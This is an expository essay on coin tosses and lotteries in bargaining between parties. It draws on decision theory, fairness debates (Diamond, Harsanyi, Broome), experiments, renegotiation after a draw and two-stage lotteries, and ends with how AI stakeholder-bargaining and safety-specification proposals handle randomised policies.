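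Other participants made a choice for each colour, and a die determined which choice counted. Someone who chooses the unknown bag for both colours has an even chance of winning, whatever the bag contains, just as with Raiffa's coin. The share of ambiguity-averse answers fell to between 25% and 29%. Rolling the die before the choices rather than after the draw from the bags made no clear difference. About half of the ambiguity-averse participants therefore seem to have treated the die as a hedge, even when it was rolled first.

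In a follow-up, the experimenters filled the unknown bag only after the die had determined which choice would count. As Baillon and colleagues read Saito, and Ke and Zhang, the die should then no longer have provided a hedge, but participants were still less ambiguity-averse than when they made a single choice. This is evidence against timing as the main explanation, though it does not show how participants reasoned.

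Fewer people seem to want the hedge when they have to choose it themselves. Monet and Vergopoulos review a 2019 experiment in which Oechssler and colleagues offered participants a bet that combined a coin with an ambiguous draw, where the coin could remove the ambiguity. Only about a third of the ambiguity-averse participants took it, whether the coin or the draw came first. In a 2021 experiment by Oechssler and Roomets, such a bet paid slightly more than a plain coin bet and was better in every state if the coin came last. About a third of participants still chose the plain bet.

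A mediator therefore cannot assume that a coin toss will reassure ambiguity-averse parties, and changing the timing of the toss may not help. Better explanations may not remove the aversion either. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2024), further clarification of the decision moved participants' choices towards the predictions of ambiguity-aversion models, which suggests that confusion alone does not explain such choices.

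## Whether a fair chance has value and what it costs to be gambled over

So far, the parties have judged a coin toss by the policies it might bring and by what they know or feel about the odds. They may also care that a coin decided the matter. Some people think a draw treats both sides fairly in a way that an outright choice does not, and others resent leaving an important question to luck. Either attitude can change how much a party values a draw between policies A and B, even if that party handles probabilities exactly as expected utility requires.

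### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

In 1955 Harsanyi asked how a society should rank lotteries that affect its members. He showed that if the society and its members all maximise expected utility, and the society follows its members' preferences whenever these agree, it must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the members' utilities (Peitler and Schlag 2024, *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*). The theorem does not determine the weights.

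The economist Peter Diamond replied with a counterexample (Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*). In its simplest form, two people want a good that nobody can divide. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1 and the other has 0. Three claims about this case all look plausible:

1. The two people have equal claims, so giving the good to one is exactly as good as giving it to the other.
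2. Tossing a fair coin is better than giving the good outright to either of them, because each then has a chance.
3. The society's ranking satisfies independence, so a mixture of two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either.

The claims contradict each other because no choice of weights in Harsanyi's sum makes a coin toss the best option. With equal weights, the sum is 1 whether one person gets the good outright or a coin decides. With unequal weights, the sum is highest when the favoured person gets the good, lowest when the other person does, and in between when a coin decides.

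Diamond rejected the third claim. He accepted the principle behind it for individuals, who may reasonably care only about final results, but thought that a society also has an interest in how it reaches them. Multiplying the two people's expected utilities gives a ranking consistent with his view, since an outright gift scores 1 × 0 = 0 and the coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is the Nash product with disagreement at zero. Anyone who interprets Nash's solution as a group's preference therefore attributes to the group a liking for mixtures that neither party has.

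### The replies of Harsanyi and Broome

Harsanyi answered in 1975 by rejecting the second claim. He held that people who decide for others should meet standards of rationality at least as strict as those who decide only for themselves. Officials often have good reasons to hold a lottery, since it prevents favouritism and may reduce resentment, but Harsanyi saw no reason to toss the coin apart from such ordinary benefits. He also suggested that everyone has already been through a lottery in the accidents of birth. This is weak consolation for the person who misses out, because it would equally excuse any later favouritism.

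The philosopher John Broome, in work from 1984 onwards, tried to keep all three intuitions by describing the outcomes more fully. If somebody hands the good to one person outright, the other has been treated unfairly, whereas the loser of a fair draw has had a chance. Broome counts this unfairness as part of the outcome. If it is as bad as a loss of 0.1, an outright gift has a total value of 0.9, while either result of a coin toss has a total value of 1. The coin toss is then better than the gift, and the society's preferences still satisfy expected utility theory.

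This solution makes the procedure part of the outcome, so "the first person gets the good after a fair draw" differs from "the first person gets the good outright", and the coin toss is no longer a mixture of the two outright gifts. In Nash's theory, we found the value of the draw between A and B by averaging the values of A and B. Now we have to ask the parties about the draw separately. We also cannot ask them how they would value "A after a fair draw" if they were certain to get it, because if A were certain, it would not come from a draw.

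The description also has to include the odds, because a draw that gives one side a 99% chance is hardly fair. But if no two lotteries share an outcome, any pattern of choices fits expected utility, and the theory no longer predicts anything. Broome answers that we should distinguish two outcomes only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. This gives the theory some content again, but it also brings back the original disagreement, since Harsanyi would deny that a fair draw is a good enough reason for such a preference.

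### A solution that gains nothing from randomising

In *Rational Bargaining*, the economist Philipp Peitler takes Harsanyi's side and asks what follows for bargaining. He imagines an arbitrator who decides for the parties and satisfies expected utility. This arbitrator can never think a coin toss better than both of its possible results, or worse than both. Peitler turns these two restrictions into axioms for a solution that may contain several agreements:

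- No benefit of randomisation: an agreement that belongs to the solution when lotteries are unavailable still belongs to it when they become available.
- Convexity: if lotteries are available and two agreements belong to the solution, so does every draw between them.

The Nash solution breaks the first of these axioms. In the running example, it selects C when the parties can choose only among the three policies, but selects the even draw once they can use lotteries. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes the same switch. In Peitler's example, which has no compromise, both solutions also move to an even draw once lotteries are available.

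Peitler's alternative is the relative utilitarian solution. It divides each party's gain over disagreement by the largest gain that party could get, and selects the agreements for which the sum of these ratios is highest. In the running example, each party's largest gain is 1, so the division changes nothing. A, B and every draw between them tie at 1.2, while C's sum is only 1.0.

Besides his two axioms, Peitler assumes efficiency, invariance, equal treatment of parties in symmetric problems and the weak form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which applies only if each party's largest possible utility stays the same. The proof for two parties can start from A and B:

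1. Suppose that the only options are A, B and some agreements that are worse for both parties or for one of them. By efficiency and equal treatment, the solution consists of A and B.
2. Now allow lotteries. A and B stay in the solution because randomising has no benefit, and convexity adds every draw between them.
3. Any other problem with a highest sum of 1.2 and the same largest utilities fits inside this one. By weak independence, its solution consists of whichever of its agreements lie on the line from A to B. C is below the line, so it is out.

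The same steps work for any other highest sum, and invariance extends the result to any utility scale.

This is the weighted-sum method with equal weights, and Peitler leaves the tie unbroken instead of using the Nash product to choose the even draw. An arbitrator may still toss a coin to break the tie, but this protects the parties only as long as the tie is exact. If we raise the second party's utility for A from 0.2 to 0.21, the relative utilitarian solution is A alone, which gives the second party 0.21. The Nash solution only raises A's chance from 50% to 51%.

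The solution also depends heavily on the most each party could get. Suppose the parties add a policy D that is worth 2 to the first party and nothing to the second. All the first party's other utilities now count for half as much, so A scores 0.7, C scores 0.75, D scores 1 and B scores 1.1. Adding an option that benefits only the first party therefore leaves that party with B, its least favourite policy.

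Peitler answers the charge of unfairness by arguing that an arbitrator can give both parties equal consideration without giving them equal expected results. He cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. But those arbitrators usually hear claims of unequal strength, and deciding for the stronger claim is different from choosing between two equal ones.

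He also designs a game for an arbitrator who does not know the parties' utilities. Each party proposes an agreement and states a number for how much it is worth to each party. If the proposals are identical, the agreement takes effect. If their totals differ, the proposal with the higher total is tested. Each party can accept the proposed agreement or take a gamble that lets it choose any agreement with a probability equal to its number in the proposal, and otherwise the talks fail. A party that maximises expected utility gambles whenever its number overstates what the agreement is worth to it, so inflated proposals fail the test. The test is less reliable with a party that hates being subject to chance, because it may accept an inflated proposal to avoid the gamble.

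### Would a secret coin be as good?

Peitler thinks part of the coin's appeal comes from benefits that a theory of bargaining should leave out. A coin can settle a tie or stop a biased arbitrator from helping a friend. An unbiased arbitrator who is indifferent between A and B doesn't need a coin but is free to toss one.

The parties may also care how the arbitrator treats them. Losing a public toss may be easier to bear than being passed over, and winning may be more pleasant if the other side had a chance too. Both parties then prefer a public toss to the same toss in private, and a rational arbitrator can share that preference, because seeing the toss changes what the parties experience. To exclude such effects, Peitler imagines the arbitrator tossing the coin in private and announcing only the result. If the toss still seems better than an outright choice, the reason cannot be how the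 parties feel about it.

If fairness matters only through people's feelings, the secret toss has no advantage over an outright choice. Diamond's supporters can answer that the loser's claim was as strong as the winner's, and that even a secret toss respects this while an outright choice ignores it. We can also compare an honest toss that nobody sees with a rigged public toss that everybody believes is fair. Most people would probably say that the rigged toss wrongs the loser, even if the loser never finds out. This suggests that a fair chance has value beyond people's feelings, though it may instead show that we object to deceit.

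Peitler's argument is strongest when an arbitrator actually ranks the agreements. Two parties who negotiate directly may have no shared ranking. If the first party proposes A, the second can refuse and ask for the coin toss, which raises its utility from 0.2 to 0.6. The second party has no reason to care that the two options have the same sum of utilities.

### A price on any draw

The opposite of Diamond's second claim holds for people who dislike draws. A simple model subtracts an amount c from each party's utility whenever the parties settle the policy by an agreed draw, whichever policy results. For someone who values a fair chance, c is negative. The even draw between A and B is then worth 0.6 − c to each party, and C is still worth 0.5, so the draw is better only if c is below 0.1. A loss of 0.1 is as bad for a party as a 10% risk of getting no AI system instead of its favourite policy.

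The parties may have different costs, as in the last two rows of this table.

| First party's cost | Second party's cost | Nash solution | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Even draw | (0.60, 0.60) |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Even draw | (0.55, 0.55) |
| 0.12 | 0.12 | Compromise C | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 0.12 | 0 | 57.5% chance of A, otherwise B | (0.54, 0.54) |
| 0.25 | 0 | Compromise C | (0.50, 0.50) |

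Some draw is better than C for both parties whenever their disutilities from the gamble itself add up to less than 0.2. If only the first party minds the draw, the other can compensate it with better odds. The Nash solution in effect divides the total disutility equally between them, so a party has a reason to exaggerate its distaste for gambling, unless it exaggerates so much that the draw is abandoned.

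A fixed cost rules out lopsided draws before fair ones. With c = 0.05, a 99% chance of A is worth 0.94 to the first party and 0.16 to the second, and both would rather have A for certain. By contrast, the mixture-averse pessimist with w(p) = p² values the same draw at 0.98, close to the 0.99 of expected utility, because the discount shrinks as the result becomes more certain. The pessimist also discounts chances that nobody arranged, such as the weather, whereas a party with a procedural cost may accept those and object only when people choose to let chance decide. Once the parties have agreed to a draw, adding another policy to it does not increase the fixed cost, but two strictly mixture-averse parties should never draw among three policies.

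We can easily miss this cost if we measure utilities in the usual way. Suppose that c is 0.12 and that a party also feels this cost when it considers the lotteries in the questionnaire. It will rate C as good as a 62% chance of A, because 0.62 − 0.12 = 0.5, and B as good as a 32% chance. An analyst who assumes expected utility will average 1 and 0.32, value the even draw at 0.66 and recommend it over C. But the party values the draw at 0.48 and C at 0.5, so it prefers C.

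A disadvantage that applies only to agreed draws can also explain why a party finds C as good as an even chance of A or disagreement but rejects an even draw between A and B. If outcomes are described more fully, as Broome does, these preferences no longer violate dominance, because "B after a draw" can be worse than a disagreement that nobody chose.

### Risk without consent

Better odds do not answer every objection to a draw. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, author of *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Without exceptions, this right would forbid driving, so Hansson lets other considerations override it. He proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

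A right of this kind limits what others may do without a person's permission, even if that person would not mind the gamble. It differs from a procedural cost, which describes what a party prefers and which the other party can compensate for. In a bargaining model, we would represent the right by leaving the utilities unchanged and removing lotteries from the feasible set until the people concerned consent.

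Two parties who sign an agreement to toss a coin have consented to it, although their consent means less if refusal would leave them with nothing. The harder cases involve people who took no part in the bargaining. Suppose the second party is a union whose members will live with whichever policy wins. The members can hardly complain that the draw is riskier than A, because A would give them for certain the result they fear from the draw. They have a better complaint if C was available, because their negotiators then gave up a certain 0.5 for an even chance of 1 or 0.2.

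It is unclear how Hansson's exception applies here. The draw is to the members' advantage ex ante, because 0.6 is more than 0.5, but ex post it leaves them worse off than the compromise half the time. Settling many small disputes by lot looks more like an equitable system than holding one draw over an important policy, because a union can expect the results of many draws to even out.

### Do people value giving others a chance?

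In the laboratory, many people accept a fair draw as a substitute for a fair division. In *Fair Procedures*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) studied games in which one player makes a proposal and the other can reject it. One was a sequential battle of the sexes, where the players gain by coordinating but prefer different outcomes. Players accepted and rejected proposals in similar patterns whether the possible proposals included an equal allocation or an unbiased lottery. In another game, a random draw chose the offer, and players accepted an unequal result more readily if the draw was unbiased. Existing models of fairness, which considered only final payoffs or the other player's intentions, did not explain these results.

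The players in those games wanted a fair chance for themselves. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk*, tested whether people will give a chance to someone else. They recruited 128 people in Amsterdam and made some of them dictators, who each divided ten tokens between themselves and a passive recipient. The tokens had three meanings:

- In the deterministic version, each token was worth a tenth of a money prize.
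- In the non-competitive version, each token gave a 10% chance of the prize, with separate dice for the two players, so both could win.
- In the competitive version, each token also gave a 10% chance, but one die decided for both, so exactly one player won.

The competitive version is close to Diamond's example. With equal prizes of €20, either the dictator gets €20 or the recipient does. A dictator who prefers the first result and cares only about results should keep all the tokens, however generous they are when dividing money. A dictator who cares only about giving fair chances should treat the competitive and non-competitive versions alike.

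Neither prediction was right. About half of the participants were completely selfish, and 35 dictators gave something in the deterministic version. Le Lec (2019) reports in *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale* that, with equal prizes, these 35 gave an average of 2.43 tokens in the deterministic version, 1.98 in the non-competitive version and 1.34 in the competitive one. They would therefore give a rival a 13% chance of winning, which is far from an even draw. About 32% of them clearly cared about chances, 15% clearly cared about results, 25% fitted both descriptions and 28% fitted neither. The recipients later learned what their dictators had chosen, so some dictators may have given a token just to look generous.

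Brock, Lange and Ozbay reported a similar experiment in 2013 and also concluded that both chances and results matter. Le Lec and Krawczyk replied in a 2016 comment that the closest comparison in the data did not support this conclusion. Average gifts did not differ significantly between a version with sure money and versions in which the players shared chances. Gifts did fall when dictators kept sure money and could pass on only chances, but dictators might have given less simply because they thought a 1% chance of $10 was worth less than ten cents. Recipients also usually could not tell how generous the dictator had been when chance was involved, which made selfishness easier to hide.

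A random draw is more attractive to people who would otherwise do badly. Grimm, Kocher and colleagues (2020), in *Sharing or gambling?*, found that people took relatively more risk when they were in the worse social position than when they decided alone, but changed little or not at all when they were in the better position. *Parity Promotes Peace*, an experiment on costly conflict, found that giving players a fair coin to settle the matter reduced conflict, especially when they were equally strong. A stronger player has less reason to accept even odds. Still, players often avoided a fight when the theory predicted one, so some accepted the coin even though fighting looked more profitable.

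### Coins in serious decisions

Attitudes to coin tosses are less favourable when a third party has to decide something important. In *Decisions by coin toss*, Keren and Teigen (2010) gave 119 students in Eindhoven a story about two people injured in a car accident when only one intensive care place was free. One was a woman of 69 and the other a man of 32 who had caused the accident. Half of the students judged whether the arguments for saving one patient were stronger than those for saving the other. The rest chose what to do, with a coin toss as one of the options. Another experiment repeated the story with questions about fairness, and a third used two patients who needed the same kidney.

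| Story | Judged the two sides equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 59% | 17% |
| Accident, with questions about fairness | 76% | 36% |
| Kidney transplant | 53% | 26% |

Keren and Teigen interpret the gap as reluctance to use a coin in situations that people admit are undecidable. The figures are also consistent with indifference, since someone who finds the two patients' claims equal and has no view about coins might pick any of the three options. If the two groups of students were alike and only those who saw a tie would toss, then about 29% of the students who saw a tie chose the coin in the first experiment, and about half did in the other two. This is roughly what indifference would produce, or somewhat more. The figures do count strongly against the idea that most people share Diamond's second claim, because people who shared it would have chosen the coin almost every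 time.

Other evidence suggests more clearly that people dislike deciding by lot. In a Swiss survey that Keren and Teigen cite, only 26% of respondents found a lottery an acceptable way to choose a site for nuclear waste. The Michigan Supreme Court reprimanded a judge who had tossed a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas. Keren and Teigen also found that people object more to an actual coin than to the abstract idea of a random device, and that they may accept a coin when it guards against a biased decision-maker. The size of c may therefore depend on how a mediator describes the draw and on whether the parties suspect favouritism.

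Decision-makers such as doctors and judges may dislike tossing a coin because we expect them to give reasons, and a toss looks like a failure to do their job. Negotiators who agree to toss a coin are not evading a duty to each other, although their members or employers may still think they are evading a duty.

### Objections to randomised trials

A randomised trial also uses chance to decide which policy people get. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies in which 5,873 participants rated decisions in nine areas, including health care and the design of self-driving cars. Some read about a decision-maker who gave everyone policy A, some about one who gave everyone policy B, and others about one who assigned people to A or B at random to see which worked better. Participants often rated the trial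 as less appropriate than either policy on its own.

This result may not show an aversion to the procedure itself, because comparing separate averages can mislead. Suppose half of the participants rate A at 2 out of 5 and B at 4, and the other half do the reverse. Both policies average 3. If everyone rates the trial at 2 because it includes a policy they dislike, the trial scores below both averages, even though nobody rates it below the policy they like less. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argued that the original analysis had this kind of problem. When they corrected it, the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested.

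Asking the same person about two policies and a randomised trial comparing them can help show whether they object to the trial itself or only to one of the policies. In five studies with 1,955 participants, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, found that people often disapproved of the trial even when they approved of both policies. An objection to the worse policy cannot explain this, so at least some people mind the procedure itself.

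People who disapprove of trials may have a different objection from a party who refuses a coin toss. A trial gives different people different treatments and uses them to gather information, often without asking them. A draw between A and B puts both parties under one policy, and it happens only if they agree to it. Some of the disapproval of trials may therefore come from the lack of consent, which better odds would not fix, so these ratings do not directly measure c.

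## Two-stage lotteries, timing and renegotiation after the draw

When the parties agree to toss a coin between policies A and B, the toss is worth 0.6 to each of them. If the coin selects A, the outcome is worth 1 to the first party and 0.2 to the second. The second party would now prefer the compromise C, worth 0.5 to it, or a second toss, worth 0.6. If the second party can get either one, the first party does not get what it agreed to.

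The loser always liked B best, and it accepted the toss because the first party would not concede B. Since this problem does not depend on a change in preferences, parties who maximise expected utility have it too.

### What the loser can get

If the contract puts the selected policy into force unless both parties agree to replace it, the disagreement point is A, at (1, 0.2). Every alternative is worse for the first party, so it can refuse to renegotiate.

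If the loser can still block every policy, disagreement is worth (0, 0) again and the original bargaining problem returns. We can then apply the ordinal Nash solution's test of objections and counter-objections. Suppose the second party demands a new toss at a 50% risk that the talks collapse. A 50% chance of a new toss is worth 0.3 to it, more than the 0.2 it has. The first party gets 0.5 from holding out for A and 0.6 from conceding, so it concedes. A demand for C also succeeds, at a 55% risk of collapse. It is worth 0.225 to the second party, and the first party would get 0.45 from holding out, less than the 0.5 it gets from C.

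A second toss does not help, because its loser can also reject the result. If the parties expect every draw to end in C, they may as well choose C at the start. If reopening the talks also lowers each party's payoff by 0.1, the draw is better than C only when they expect the loser to reopen the talks less than half the time.

The agreement therefore needs some form of commitment. A penalty would have to lower the loser's payoff by more than 0.4, the difference in value to the loser between a new toss and the policy it has. It may be simpler to give a third party the power to carry out the result without asking either side again.

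### The mother who will not toss again

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives an example of someone who keeps to a draw without outside commitment. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets the treat, but like Diamond she prefers a coin toss to giving it to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss, Benjamin asks for another, and the mother refuses.

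Benjamin argues that before the toss, his mother preferred tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and that she now has the same two options. If only future possibilities matter, she should toss again. But the same reasoning would apply after the second toss and every later one, so neither child would ever get the treat.

Benjamin's argument relies on what this literature calls consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Machina rejects this principle. He holds that risks people have already borne remain relevant, so Benjamin's lost chance of winning still counts when his mother decides what to do. Her preferences are then dynamically consistent, meaning she still wants to carry out the plan she chose at the start.

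Bradley and Stefánsson calculate in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that if the mother tosses again only when Abigail wins, Benjamin has a three-quarters chance overall and Abigail has one quarter, so the second toss would make the whole procedure unfair. The same happens if only the second party in the running example may ask for a new draw. Its chance of getting B rises to 75%, the utilities become (0.4, 0.8), and the first party would rather have agreed on C. If both parties have this right, the odds stay equal, but the first draw settles nothing because whoever loses it will ask for another.

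Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a harder case. A decision-maker can give a good intact to one person, or toss a coin to decide which of two others gets it, in which case a small part of the good is lost. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances. Once the coin has landed, she could still do more good in total by giving all of it to the first person. They argue that she should keep to the result, because the chances she gave the other two were a lasting benefit that she would destroy by ignoring the toss. This argument assumes that a fair chance has value in itself, and anyone who agrees with Harsanyi that it does not will think she should give the good to the first person.

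The mother's reasoning is of limited help to a negotiator, because she is impartial and wants to treat both children fairly, whereas the loser of a negotiated draw has its own interests. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, describe a game closer to bargaining. A random draw selects either a responder or a passive player, with equal chances, to receive a whole prize, but the responder can reject the result and leave both with nothing. A responder who cares about the process will accept getting nothing, because it had an even chance of the whole prize.

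Trautmann and Wakker think people are more likely to judge the process before the draw and the result after it. They found clear evidence that people care about fair procedures in advance, but less evidence that people still care once they know the result. As of 2010, they knew of no experiment that had directly tested whether people make this switch.

### Paying to change plans

A pessimist may also want to abandon a plan for reasons unrelated to fairness. Suppose the first party has the weighting function w(p) = p² and holds a package that depends on a coin toss. Heads gives C, and tails gives a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of disagreement.

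1. If the party multiplies the probabilities, the package gives A with probability 0.375, C with probability 0.5 and disagreement with probability 0.125. Its value is 0.141 + (0.766 − 0.141) × 0.5 = 0.453. The party will pay a small fee to exchange the package for C, which is worth 0.5.
2. If the coin lands tails, the party compares C with a 75% chance of A, which is worth 0.75² = 0.56. It pays a second fee to change back, and has paid twice for what it had at the start.
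3. If the coin lands heads, the party has C, which the package would have given it anyway. It has paid one fee for nothing.

The party loses money whichever way the coin lands. Critics use examples like this to argue that violating independence is irrational. Jerry Green made a similar argument against mixture-loving parties, but the party here is mixture-averse.

The trap works only on a party that does not look ahead. Bradley and Stefánsson call such a party myopic and contrast it with sophisticated and resolute ones. A sophisticated party predicts that it would change back after tails, so it never pays the first fee. It avoids the trap but keeps a package worth 0.453, though it would prefer a guarantee of C. It would give up as much as 0.047 to bind itself in advance. A resolute party buys C and keeps it, whatever the coin shows.

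Machina's reply to the critics in effect defends the resolute party. After tails, the party still takes into account that it might have received C if the coin had landed heads, so it still prefers C and refuses the second trade. The critics assume that the party should ignore the heads branch. But independence requires a party to ignore whatever two options have in common, and a party that rejects this requirement before the draw has little reason to accept it afterwards.

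Bradley and Stefánsson accept this defence for the mother but not for people who make Allais's choices. A past chance can matter to fairness, but someone who wants to avoid risk or regret can only avoid what is still to come, so a coin that has already landed gives them no reason to choose differently. On this view, cautious people stay consistent in another way, by refusing to treat a two-stage lottery as the same as a one-stage lottery.

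### One stage or two

Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, separates reduction of compound lotteries from compound independence. Reduction means multiplying probabilities across stages. Under compound independence, a party that prefers lottery L to lottery M also prefers a two-stage lottery containing L to the same lottery with M in place of L.

Compound independence and reduction, together with continuity, imply expected utility. Suppose a party prefers L to M. By compound independence, it prefers a coin toss between L and some lottery N to a coin toss between M and N. By reduction, it must rank the corresponding one-stage mixtures the same way, as the independence axiom requires. Either compound independence or reduction alone is compatible with any preferences over one-stage lotteries. A pessimist must therefore violate one of these two conditions, and Segal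 thinks the evidence suggests that people more often violate reduction.

The pessimist in the trap satisfied reduction, but suppose it satisfies compound independence instead. It then works backwards, as Dillenberger (2010) describes in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*. It finds a certain outcome as good as each second-stage lottery, then treats these outcomes as the first-stage prizes. Tails is worth 0.5625 and heads is worth 0.5, so the package is worth 0.5 + 0.0625 × 0.25 = 0.516. The party prefers the package to C at the start and does not want to exchange it for C after tails, so it never pays either fee.

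Working backwards can also make a draw worse. Suppose the parties first toss a coin to decide whether a second draw will give A with a 75% or a 25% chance, and B otherwise. The overall chance of A is still 50%. For the first party with w(p) = p², the calculation is:

- a 75% chance of A is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5625 = 0.65;
- a 25% chance of A is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.25;
- an even chance of these two is worth 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.35.

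A single toss is worth 0.40. By symmetry, a second party with the same weighting function also loses 0.05.

| Party's preferences | Single even draw between A and B | Same odds in two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rank-dependent utility, w(p) = p² | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Disappointment aversion, b = 1 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

Some ways of dividing a draw into two stages make no difference to the party with w(p) = p². Suppose the party wins the first stage with probability q and the second with probability r, and losing the first stage brings B at once. The party multiplies the two decision weights to get q²r², which equals (qr)², the weight it gives to winning a single draw with probability qr.

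Dillenberger proves that a party who works backwards always prefers a single stage if and only if its preferences meet one condition. Whenever it likes a lottery at least as much as a definite outcome, it must still do so after both are mixed with any third lottery in the same proportion. Disappointment-averse parties prefer a single stage, but rank-dependent parties do not always prefer one unless they maximise expected utility. The pessimist, for example, valued its package at 0.516 in two stages and 0.453 in one. Dillenberger also shows that, for a broad class of preferences, splitting a lottery into enough stages can make it almost as bad as its worst prize.

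Some experiments suggest that people dislike getting news gradually. In one that Dillenberger cites, participants all committed to a fixed investment for three periods. Those who expected to hear the result of every draw invested less than those who expected to hear only the final return. In a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy, about 40% of participants fitted a theory in which people work backwards from the last stage and do not maximise expected utility. This group put a lower price on a lottery resolved gradually than on one with the same odds resolved in a single stage. The effect may be weaker when each participant makes only one choice, as in Harrison and colleagues' experiment.

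### Identical final odds, different rankings

Dillenberger and Segal (2021), in *Allocation Mechanisms without Reduction*, apply the same idea to allocating rooms to students. Some rooms face west and others east, and students learn which side they prefer only after the first stage of the procedure.

Under the trading procedure, the authorities give out rooms at random. Students who dislike their rooms can then exchange them, and a draw decides who trades if one side has too many offers. Under the queue, the authorities draw an order, and students later choose rooms in that order.

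Suppose 60% of the rooms face west and half of the students will prefer west. With trading, the 40% who receive a scarce east room are sure to get the side they prefer, because they can keep the room or exchange it. The other 60% have a five-in-six chance. With the queue, the first 80% of students can choose freely, and the remaining 20% have to take west rooms, which half of them will like. Before the draw, each procedure gives every student a 90% chance of getting the side they prefer.

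The next table gives the values for a student who works backwards and has w(p) = p², with the preferred side worth 1 and the other side 0. The second row uses different numbers of rooms and preferences.

| Rooms facing west | Students preferring west | Overall chance of preferred side | Trading | Queue | Single stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 90% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 20% | 70% | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

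The student slightly prefers trading in the first case and prefers the queue in the second. A student who reduces compound lotteries would be indifferent in both cases.

Dillenberger and Segal show that the queue always spreads students' chances more widely after the first stage than trading does. People prefer trading if they dislike this spread and the queue if they like it. Dillenberger and Segal also propose a compromise, in which a first draw puts students into priority groups with different chances of trading. This can be better than both the queue and trading for people who give extra weight to small chances of the best and worst results. It does not suit everyone. In the first case above, it would be worth only 0.72 to our pessimist if a third of the students with west rooms could always trade.

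These rankings are theoretical. Dillenberger and Segal assume that students work backwards, and they find no conclusive evidence on which attitude to timing is most common. Experimental results vary with the kind of outcome, how the experimenter describes the choice and the shape of the odds. An authority would therefore need to learn its own students' attitudes before choosing the best procedure.

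### When to draw and what to announce

Before the draw, the parties should agree on everything except the choice between A and B, including who will carry out the result. If they leave a question open, the loser can withhold agreement on it while asking for new terms. After the draw, the parties should put the selected policy into effect at once. This advice applies however the parties handle probabilities, because the loser of any draw between A and B would prefer a different result.

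An early draw also helps parties who have to commit staff or money in advance. If the policies' results depend on events with unknown odds, it may also matter whether the coin is tossed before or after those events, as it did for ambiguity-averse parties.

Holding one draw and announcing only the final policy is usually safer. A mediator who first announces a shortlist, or says that one side is now the favourite, turns a single draw into two stages. Dillenberger and Segal suggest that people who submit their preferences to an algorithm and learn nothing until the end will probably not see the process as a compound lottery. A mediator could therefore publish the full procedure in advance and keep any intermediate results private until the end.

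This second piece of advice assumes that the parties evaluate each stage separately and dislike gradual news. None of these experiments tested that assumption on negotiators choosing a shared policy, and the pessimist's package shows that even a party who works backwards may prefer two stages. Before the parties sign, a mediator can describe the complete procedure to each of them, including what they will learn and when, and ask whether they prefer it to C.

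Repeated dealings can replace some of the legal commitment. Trautmann and Wakker suggest that organisations can keep people in a fair process despite occasional bad results, as long as those people expect to gain over time. Suppose the parties draw between A and B every year, and a loser can force a move to C only by ending the draws for good. A loser that does so gains 0.3 this year and gives up an expected 0.1 in each later year. If it values all years equally, it will accept the result when it expects more than three further draws. With fewer than three draws left, it would gain by forcing C, so an agreement with a known end date still needs a binding contract.

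## AI methods that mix policies on behalf of several stakeholders

Developers have several methods for building AI systems that serve people who want different things, and some let the system choose at random. The system may draw one policy at the start and keep it, or draw a new answer to every question. Most of the methods value a lottery at the average of its possible results. This suits stakeholders who maximise expected utility, and it does little harm when a system makes thousands of small draws. But when a single draw fixes the policy for years, this valuation can favour a lottery that every stakeholder likes less than an available compromise.

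### Safety specifications and bargaining between stakeholders

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model predicts the effects of the system's actions, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The specification contains society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally set by collective deliberation. The definition of a guaranteed safe system does not specify how people who disagree should settle on these criteria, and it does not mention bargaining or lotteries between policies.

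*Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from the British research funding agency ARIA, is more specific about stakeholders. It invited research on "quantitative bargaining solutions" for irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences. It suggested, for example, mapping the efficient trade-offs with multi-objective reinforcement learning and then finding a policy that implements the bargaining solution. ARIA later funded six teams to work on this and other social questions about the programme. The call's description of the bargaining problem does not mention lotteries either, although it includes different risk tolerances.

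Randomising would matter here because the guarantee may be probabilistic. Suppose a verifier shows that policy A causes a serious accident with probability at most 1%, and policy B with probability at most 3%. An even draw between them then causes one with probability at most 2%. If the specification allows 2%, the draw passes, but half the time it selects B, which would have failed on its own. Stakeholders who judge risk only before the draw can accept this, but others could insist that every policy in the draw meet the limit.

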